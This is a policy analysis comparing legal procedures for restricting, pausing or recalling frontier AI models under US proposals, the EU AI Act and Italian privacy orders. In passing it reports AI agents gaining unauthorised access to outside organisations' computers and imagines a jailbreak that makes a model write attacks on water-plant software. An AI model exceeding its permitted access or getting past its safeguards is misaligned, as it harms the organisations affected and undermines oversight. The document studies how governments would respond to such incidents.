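OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

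The blueprint does not specify a number of days, a threshold for "most capable" or a test for when CAISI is ready. The last omission may matter most, since the requirement would never take effect if Congress never funded CAISI properly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) adds that several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. She concludes that an evaluator without the power to refuse is closer to a well-funded team of government testers whose results the developer must disclose than to a gate.

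Disclosure still has some value, because a company that released a model after CAISI had publicly warned against it would face angry customers and, if the warning proved right, lawsuits. The plan also keeps a single official from deciding what the public may use, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the document "exceeds expectations a lot". But liability after a catastrophe would not undo the harm, and OpenAI proposes no way to stop a model already in use.

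### When the evaluator is late

If three companies submit models in the same month and CAISI can finish only two evaluations in time, the third model goes on sale untested under OpenAI's plan. Khan observes that the rule restricts companies least when CAISI is most overloaded. An administration that disliked regulation could cause this every time by cutting CAISI's budget.

Blocking the third model also has drawbacks. The company loses sales because of a queue it did not cause, and an official who wants a favour from it can hold up the model by doing nothing. Nobody needs to sign an order or give a reason, so a court would have little to review. Users are also harmed if the model is better than the old one at, say, finding flaws in hospital software.

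The rules for drug trials offer some support for OpenAI's choice, since a new trial may start after 30 days if the FDA does not respond. But that default is tolerable because the FDA can still stop the trial at any time afterward, and OpenAI's plan includes no such power.

Anthropic's framework has no automatic rule, but a missing evaluation is one of its four grounds for action, so the agency could ask for a ban on the developer's next models until the evaluation is done. That gives developers a strong reason to hire evaluators early. However, the ground applies no matter who caused the delay. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually do some of these evaluations itself, and a slow agency could then seek a ban over a delay it had caused. Requiring the agency to go to court would reduce this danger, because a judge would ask why the evaluation was late.

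Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic release. This seems the better rule, if the law allows only one extension and requires the evaluator to say in writing what remains to be tested. When the extension ends, the decision to allow release should depend on whether the government could still act afterward. A hosted model can go on sale, provided officials have a lawful way to pause it if the late results are bad. A longer wait is easier to justify if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because they can't be withdrawn once published. The review period should start only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluator needs, or a company could use up the time by sending material late.

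### Whether the proposals suit their authors

Critics of both plans object that large developers are proposing the rules for their own industry. Khan likens OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. She worries more about measurement, because under OpenAI's plan CAISI would develop its tests with the leading companies and rely partly on their data. Those companies could then influence what counts as dangerous even if Congress wrote a neutral law.

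The argument that regulation would act as a tollbooth for competitors is weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which exempts any company that earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion a year on research. A competitor that can spend $1 billion on research can afford an evaluator. But established companies already have safety teams and relationships with federal testers, which a newcomer would have to build. Amodei also said that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its proposals, which gives its preferred version an advantage over drafts without financial backing.

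It is fairer to judge a proposal by whether it would constrain the company that wrote it. Anthropic's proposal would let a court or an agency take Claude off the market. That is a real concession, though Anthropic would also want the proposal's safeguards on that power for itself. OpenAI's proposal would require testing, audits and disclosure, but would never let CAISI stop an OpenAI product. It would also override state laws on the same risks, which Anthropic opposes unless Congress first enacts a federal system at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes.

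Lieu takes a similar position on state law and would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, which should give his ideas more weight in the new Congress. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

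## The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. Its most severe option is to take a model off the European market. The two comparable American emergency bills were still in committee when this power took effect.

The Act covers any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can therefore issue orders to Anthropic or OpenAI, but only about what they supply in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities could seriously harm health, safety, rights or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained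 with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and Anthropic's framework uses the same threshold.

### From a warning to an order

The process can start with a formal alert from a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. The alert goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires only that the experts have "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel to support the alert and then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the office can delay that by asking for more information.

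The Commission can also start an inquiry without an alert. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's procedural rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests officials run.

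*Article 93* contains the power to issue an order.

| Step | Must it come before a restriction or recall? | Finding required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alert (Article 90) | No | Reason to suspect a concrete risk | Two weeks for the AI Office to decide |
| Information request (91) | No | The information is needed to assess compliance | The Commission sets one for the reply |
| Evaluation (92) | Not expressly | Earlier information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigation | The Commission sets one for access, but none applies to the testing |
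| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (93) | | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The next line, which covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, contains no such condition. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harshest measures than for a milder one. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and a recall without solid evidence of danger would be hard to defend. However, a developer would have to sue to get a ruling.

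The Act also does not make clear what recalling a model involves. It defines a recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, as getting a product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal only prevents further supply. The difference is small for a hosted model, but a recall of downloaded weights would depend on the cooperation of the people who hold them.

The Commission's power under Article 93 is worded as a "request", but it can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

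### The developer's rights

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that makers of products such as toys and machinery already have under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). A recital to the Act, reproduced online by Springlex (2024), describes these rights as a safeguard. Before issuing an order, officials must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. They must also state the exact grounds for the order and tell the company how to challenge it.

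In urgent cases, the Commission can act before hearing the company, but it must then hear the company "as soon as possible" and review the order promptly. Neither step has a deadline in days, and the Commission reviews its own decision.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This process is more orderly than the talks that ended the June order against Anthropic, because the commitments must concern the risk and the Commission must adopt a formal decision. But Article 93 doesn't require the commitments to have an end date, so a developer could remain bound long after the danger had passed.

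Developers have stronger procedural rights when the Commission is considering a fine. They get at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents under confidentiality terms, while the company sees redacted versions. CFIUS has no similar arrangement. Access to documents begins only after the preliminary findings and does not cover the Commission's internal documents. A developer facing an urgent restriction would have to rely on the general right to see its file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

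A developer normally has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul an order. The order stays in force unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious, irreparable harm before the final judgment. The president then weighs the competing interests. Because money can make up for lost revenue later, the loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large American developer would struggle to meet that test based on lost European sales alone. It could eventually claim damages for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, a remedy that the American Administrative Procedure Act does not provide.

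### The interim power in the procedural rules

The Commission's fastest route is to order interim measures under Article 5(3) of its procedural rules. It adopted the rules on July 20, 2026. They entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can order measures such as keeping a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It also needs a finding that the developer has broken the AI Act, but only a prima facie one, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight.

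A developer that had complied with every duty would fall outside the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model, however dangerous its model was. This limit may not matter much in practice, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so officials could often treat a serious danger as evidence of a breach.

More seriously, the Commission may not have had the authority to write this rule. It relied on two provisions of the Act, one about arrangements for evaluations and the other about procedures for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. By contrast, the EU's legislators wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures against large online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that only the legislators could grant.

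The Commission could reasonably reply that the new rule only organises powers it already had, since Article 93 lets it restrict a model and Article 94 allows urgent action before a hearing. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the EU's Court of Justice found that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation did not mention them. The Court reasoned that final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission would have a reasonable chance of winning, but it would be safer to base an urgent order on Articles 93 and 94 as well.

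Article 5(3) also sets no time limit on interim measures, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after at most 45 days. Legislators could fix both weaknesses by putting the power in the AI Act with a time limit.

### What the Commission has done since August

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before enforcement began. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged. Enforcement starts later, in August 2027, for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

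The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received requests, and Cornelißen notes that most were not already in informal contact with the office. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

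The Commission faced questions about AI agents that had broken into outsiders' computers, in some cases before its powers took effect. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face breach, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

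Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test stops being exempt once the model is inside another company's network. That seems the better reading, but no court has ruled on it.

By December 6 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not announced any order restricting a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

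The law would let the Commission stop a model within days, but the first months of enforcement suggest that it would find this difficult. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). More than four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the breach in July and the assessment of its reply, but that delay is a poor guide to an emergency because the breach was over and officials had no reason to hurry. Officials could act quickly on a developer's own report or on tests already done. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would give the Commission a head start if either proved dangerous. If officials had to begin with an information request and their own evaluation, an order would probably take weeks or months.

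### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A national privacy regulator has already shut down an AI service much faster. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details to other users. Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A rule for urgent cases allowed him to act alone, though the authority's board had to ratify the order later. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

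The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities temporarily or permanently ban the processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no apparent legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

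On April 11 the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data and to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use. OpenAI also had to offer a way to correct or erase false information and ask Italian users their age. It had until September 30 to add stronger age checks. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after it went offline. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The ruling did not settle whether the emergency stop had been justified, because the case concerned the fine.

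The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. On January 28, 2025, it asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and whether the company stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient and barred the company from processing Italian users' data. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

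### Whether privacy law was a sound basis

Privacy law was a proper basis for the complaints about data. The ChatGPT order also had strengths, since OpenAI learned within two weeks exactly what it had to fix and the conditions matched the grounds. In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic neither prompt, specific instructions nor conditions that matched the grounds.

The urgency is harder to justify. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the other problems had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. The Garante could have ordered a privacy notice and an age check by a fixed date while the service kept running. Blocking Italian users also did not affect the data OpenAI had already used for training. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. The Garante may have had good reasons for starting with the most popular service, but the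 difference in treatment made the order look arbitrary.

The DeepSeek order is easier to defend, because a company that denies being subject to the law is unlikely to correct a violation voluntarily. But the Garante acted after two days instead of waiting the full 20, and it published no list of conditions like the one it had given OpenAI.

Neither order would have been much use against a dangerous capability. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still run it on their own computers. This hardly mattered for privacy, because a local copy sends no data to China. If the model had been able to help someone build a weapon, the local copies would have been the main problem. An official who used privacy law against such a danger would also have to invent a data-protection reason, and the developer could meet the stated conditions without making the model safer.

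The AI Act leaves national authorities' privacy powers in place, but they now have less freedom to use them against OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so any national authority could act. It has since established one in Ireland, so the Irish regulator now normally takes the lead. Another country's authority can still issue an emergency order lasting up to three months.

### Protection from selective use

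Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the 27 member governments cannot each decide to recall one under the Act. The Commission must also inform the AI Board of its measures. The Board cannot veto them, but informing it makes it harder for officials to pursue a grudge, as the involvement of many departments does in CFIUS.

A foreign developer's best protection is the General Court. Unlike an American company facing an export-control order, the developer can ask judges to examine whether the evidence supports the restriction. The treaties also list "misuse of powers" as a ground for annulling a decision, but the developer would need objective evidence that officials acted for a purpose other than the stated one, which is usually hard to find. EU law also requires equal treatment of comparable cases, and the developer could more easily show that a competitor's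 equivalent model had stayed on sale.

American developers may still worry that the Commission would use its powers over AI models to gain leverage in trade talks, since it also negotiates trade for the EU. The EU's broad definition of systemic risk adds to this worry by giving officials many possible grounds for restricting a model. CSIS found that the European approach covers infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. No public evidence shows that the Commission has used its AI powers as a bargaining tool.

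The agent incidents may be an early test of whether the Commission treats companies equally. On September 18, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The investigations expected in December concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be because Google disclosed its incident later, or the Commission may be questioning Google privately. If the Commission restricts one company's model and not another's, it should publish a comparison of the incidents and of each company's safeguards at the time.

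## One hazard under each procedure: speed, error and misuse compared

Suppose an American company releases a hosted model on Monday, March 1, 2027. On Thursday an outside tester tells the government that a short prompt gets past the model's safeguards and makes it write working attacks on the software that runs water-treatment plants. The developer confirms the bypass but says older models can write the same attacks. Nobody knows of a criminal who has found the prompt.

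The case is fictional, but the timing is realistic, since Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order three days after releasing Fable 5. Officials would have to decide before anyone had checked the developer's claim.

### The same report under six sets of rules

Under a rule modelled on the clinical hold, one official could stop the model by telephone on March 4. The FDA (2018) leaves both imposing and lifting holds to its division directors, so the developer would have to convince the same official who stopped the model. Written reasons could take until April 3. If the developer did not wait for the reasons and finished a better filter in two weeks, about as fast as Anthropic did, the agency would have until April 17 to reply. The model could be offline for 44 days without anyone missing a deadline.

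CFIUS could do nothing, because nobody is buying the company. A committee with similar rules would first have to finish its risk analysis, and intelligence officials normally get 30 days for their part. In the Ralls case, the committee's first order came 27 days after the company filed. A committee might catch a mistake before the model went offline, but attackers might find the prompt in the meantime.

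Lutnick's June 2026 method is the fastest, since an export-control letter could take effect the same evening, but it suits this hazard badly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the letter by cutting off only foreigners, and an American who wanted to attack a water plant would keep access.

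The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would also allow an order on March 4 if the Secretary of Commerce thought an attack on a water plant could be large enough to count as a catastrophe under the bill. Once its filter was ready on March 18, the developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer by April 1. It should put its best evidence in that request, because the Secretary could summarily reject a second one that did not rest largely on new facts. If the developer instead disputed how severe an attack could be, it might have to wait until April 18 to go to court.

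Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not order anything on March 4, because a test result is not an incident. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the department investigate and subpoena the developer's records. If attackers then used the model to cause $100 million in damage, the department could probably shut the model down the same day.

The European Commission could restrict the model only in the EU. The developer would normally have until at least March 18 to respond, but in an urgent case the Commission could act first.

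| Procedure | First restriction | Written reasons | Independent review | Longest duration without a fresh finding | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-hold style | Same day | Within 30 days | Court, perhaps only after a written refusal to lift the hold | No limit | Agency names a ground; developer must then satisfy it |
| CFIUS style | Probably days to weeks | Unclassified summary, usually a few days before action | Court can hear due-process claims but cannot review the President's findings | 105 days for a suspension; no limit for a presidential order | Government needs "credible evidence", but no court checks the President's |
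| June 2026 method | Same day | None required | Court can hear only constitutional claims and claims of clear excess of power | No limit | In practice, the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Same day | Preliminary basis with the order; full finding with a final order | Court, within 45 days if a final order follows | 45 days, then 90 | Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None on a test result; same day after an incident | None required for the developer | Court, at once | No limit | Secretary must determine that an incident occurred; the bill sets no standard of proof |
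| EU AI Act | Within days if urgent; otherwise after ten working days or more | With the order | Court, at once | No limit | Commission must justify the order; developer must show irreparable harm to suspend it |

Four of the six procedures could stop the model within days of the tester's report. The procedures differ much more in what happens afterwards. Only the FRONTIER Act makes every order expire, and none of the six guarantees an independent ruling by a set date. Aviation law gives a separate board five days to decide whether an emergency exists, so a short deadline can work if the question is narrow enough.

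### How serious is the bypass?

The tester and the developer agree on what happened but not on how much it matters. Anthropic pointed out after the June order that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond widely available tools, including weaker models;
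- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find it.

On this scale, the water-plant prompt is easy to use, hard to find and fairly narrow. Only its score on the first point is disputed, and an outside laboratory could probably settle that within days by giving the same tasks to older models. None of the six procedures expressly requires that comparison. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell competing models. All of them would benefit from a scale that rates most bypasses as minor, so a government should set the cut-off.

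### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause costs money whether or not the hazard is real. Let C be its cost per day, including the developer's lost sales and the work its customers cannot do. Let L be the loss per day that the pause would prevent if the hazard is real, and p the probability that it is. The expected benefit of a day's pause is pL, so the pause is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L, the break-even probability.

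Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause costs $10 million a day and a real hazard would cause $100 million of avoidable damage a day. The break-even probability is then 10%. An official who thinks the tester has a 20% chance of being right should order the pause, even though the tester is probably wrong.

| Length of pause | Cost if the hazard is not real | Damage avoided if it is |
|---|---|---|
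| 5 days | $50 million | $500 million |
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | $180 million | $1.8 billion |
| 45 days, the FRONTIER Act's provisional limit | $450 million | $4.5 billion |
| 90 days, the limit for each final order | $900 million | $9 billion |

If a mistaken provisional order ran for its full 45 days and a final order followed, the two would together cost $1.35 billion. If an independent reviewer caught the mistake on day 5, the cost would be $50 million. On these figures, each day of delay in correcting a mistake costs another $10 million, so early review is worth paying for.

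The developer's argument about older models is about the value of L. If attackers who lost this model could still do 80% of the damage with another one, the pause would prevent only $20 million a day, and the break-even probability would rise to 50%. If other models were perfect substitutes, L would be zero and no probability could justify the pause.

### Why a renewal needs better evidence

The formula gives the same break-even probability for a five-day pause as for a ninety-day one, because costs and benefits both grow in proportion to the pause's length. The case for a higher threshold at renewal therefore depends on how the daily costs and benefits change over time.

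By then, officials should know more. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the hazard is real and run a test that flags nine in ten real hazards but also one in ten that aren't real. In 100 such cases, the test flags 18 of the 20 real hazards and 8 of the other 80, so a flagged hazard has a 69% chance of being real. Of the 74 that pass, two are real, or about 3%. The result should put the officials' estimate well above or well below the 10% threshold.

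The threshold should also rise. Customers who would wait a week for a model may sign with a competitor after six weeks, which raises C. Water companies can fix the software that the model attacks, which lowers L. If C doubles to $20 million by day 45 and L halves to $50 million, the break-even probability becomes 40%. A hazard that the test confirmed still justifies a pause. But if officials ran no test and still think the chance is 20%, they should let the order lapse.

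A law could therefore let an official issue a short-term order based on a credible report, but require proof that the danger is more likely than not before anyone extends it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, requiring first a "preliminary determination" and then a full written finding. After that, the standard stays the same however often the Secretary renews the order. A clinical hold or an export-control letter can continue without new evidence.

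### Where the formula breaks down

Some losses have no sensible daily value. An attack on a water supply could kill people on the first night, and no later saving would offset those deaths. Officials facing such a loss should act at a lower probability than the formula gives, particularly when the pause is short and easy to undo. The same argument gives developers some protection, because a long pause could bankrupt a small company, which is also irreversible.

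The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a pause increases the danger. Just Security reported that allied governments were already using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut them off in June. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". If the water companies in the invented case use the model to find flaws before attackers do, a complete pause might make them less safe. Exempting known defenders would lower C and let them keep fixing those flaws, but officials would need to have identified the defenders in advance.

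A narrower order is often the better choice. Suppose the developer could switch off only the model's cybersecurity work, at a cost of $1 million a day, and prevent 90% of the damage. That restriction would be worth its cost if the chance of a real hazard were above about 1%. A full pause would cost another $9 million a day and prevent only another $10 million of damage, so it would be worth the extra cost only if officials were more than 90% sure the hazard was real.

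A restriction often relies on the same kind of filter that has just failed. Fable 5 already redirects blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a partial shutdown is technically possible. But on March 4 nobody would know whether the new filter worked. A sensible order might stop the whole model for a few days, then become a restriction as soon as testers had checked the filter.

### 45 and 90 days between releases

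A pause feels longer to a developer when newer models arrive sooner. Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 and released Fable 5 on June 9, about six to ten weeks later. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 seventeen days after that release and opened it to the public on July 9. By September, European officials were testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If competitors kept to that pace in the invented case, one would preview a comparable model on March 18 and sell it to everyone from March 31. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last until April 18. A final order issued that day could last until July 17, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. The pace is based on only a few dates from one summer, and the government itself delayed GPT-5.6. Still, a 45-day order could easily cover most of the time when a model is the best available, and a 90-day extension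 could cover the rest.

Pausing a model also protects the public much less once a competitor sells one with the same dangerous ability. Anyone reviewing the order on day 45 should therefore test the models on sale that week, not those on sale when the order began. If the new models fail in the same way, officials should restrict them too or lift the first order.

### Matching each kind of misuse to a safeguard

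So far we have assumed that officials are honest. The table lists six ways they could misuse a pause, with a rule that would make each one harder. The delays are rough estimates.

| Misuse | Safeguard | Delay to the first order | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | A statement, sent with the order, of the dangerous ability, the evidence and the feared harm | An hour or two | A full finding within days |
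| Selective targeting | The same test on comparable models within five days | None | Testers' time, and perhaps orders against other models |
| Unrelated concessions | Published conditions that address only the hazard and end with it | None | A few more days of talks |
| Restarted clocks | Approval by an outside body for anything beyond 45 days in total | None | A dangerous model may return if the body is late |
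| Secret evidence | A security-cleared expert who examines the file for the developer | None | Several days before the hearing |
| Informal pressure | A written record of any request, stating that the company may refuse | Under an hour | Less room for quiet cooperation |

Most of these safeguards apply after the model is offline, so they would not slow an emergency order. They would take up officials' time in the following weeks, when speed matters less and mistakes do more harm.

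Written reasons guard against pretext only if a reviewer can reject them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, argues that courts should give "emergency" its ordinary meaning of a sudden and unexpected crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants judges to review claims of emergency fully, without deferring to the President. At least one judge disagrees, viewing such claims as political questions that courts cannot review. Full review would be harder for an AI hazard than for a claim that illegal migration is an "invasion", because a judge would need expert help to assess a cyberattack test, though not to tell whether officials ran one.

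**Selective targeting.** Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and it warned in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But if it is right, a law that allowed a pause whenever "safeguards fail" would let officials target any developer they liked. Running the same test on competing models would reveal whether they had singled one out. It would also protect honest officials, who could show that the model they paused was worse than the others.

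**Unrelated concessions.** A developer losing $10 million a day may agree to almost anything, so the rule should also cover promises that the developer supposedly volunteers, at least until the order ends. Officials could still negotiate wider cooperation once the model was back online, when they would get less but the developer's agreement would be more clearly voluntary.

**Repeated renewal.** Officials can keep a temporary order in force past its original expiry date by repeatedly renewing it, as a dispute over a coal plant shows. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run during an emergency. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) explains that an order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days but can be renewed. In May 2025, the department ordered the J.H.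 Campbell plant in Michigan to stay open just before its planned closure. Michigan Public's *Feds renew order to keep J.H. Campbell coal plant open* (2026) reported that the department then renewed the order every 90 days.

Michigan and others sued, and on September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the power covers a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate federal action, and that the department had not identified such a risk. The original 90 days had run out more than a year earlier. On November 13 the department issued a seventh order for the plant (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). The plant's owner, which says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, is trying to recover its costs from electricity customers, an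 option that a paused AI developer would not have.

Officials have sometimes used this power more narrowly. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the department issued an emergency order for only four hours on each of two days, the shortest that the Congressional Research Service found. The statute allows both broad and narrow orders, so its 90-day limit does not explain the difference.

The FRONTIER Act has much the same weakness, because the Secretary can keep renewing a final order by making new findings. The Campbell orders suggest that an official who wants to continue an order will usually find a reason. A second decision-maker therefore matters more than the exact number of days an order can last.

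Some reformers would impose shorter limits. The Volokh Conspiracy post proposes 30 days for emergencies that a President declares, quoting a House report that called emergencies "by their nature rare and brief". One bill in the U.S. Congress would give a declared emergency an initial period of 20 sitting days, which usually takes more than a month. Both proposals concern national emergencies, which affect many people and suit a vote in Congress. A dispute about one company's safeguards needs someone who can read test results, so a judge or technical board should decide on renewal. The law could allow one extension of a few days so that a dangerous model doesn't return because the reviewer was late.

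The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override an order, and it wants court review and mandatory disclosure to apply whichever law officials use. The second idea is more valuable, because without it officials could avoid these checks by going back to export controls.

An expert who reviews secret evidence needs a security clearance before the emergency, because getting one can take months. The law could create a standing list of cleared experts and let the developer choose from it. The expert could not tell the developer what the secret file contained, but could tell the judge if it did not support the order.

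Time limits don't protect a developer from informal pressure, because they apply only once officials issue an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary published the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. If officials in the invented case telephoned on March 4 and suggested a delay, the developer would probably agree, and none of the deadlines in this comparison would start. The best existing answer is the FDA's rule that comments are "solely advisory" unless a hold order accompanies them. An AI law could add that any informal request for a delay lapses after a week unless officials issue an order.
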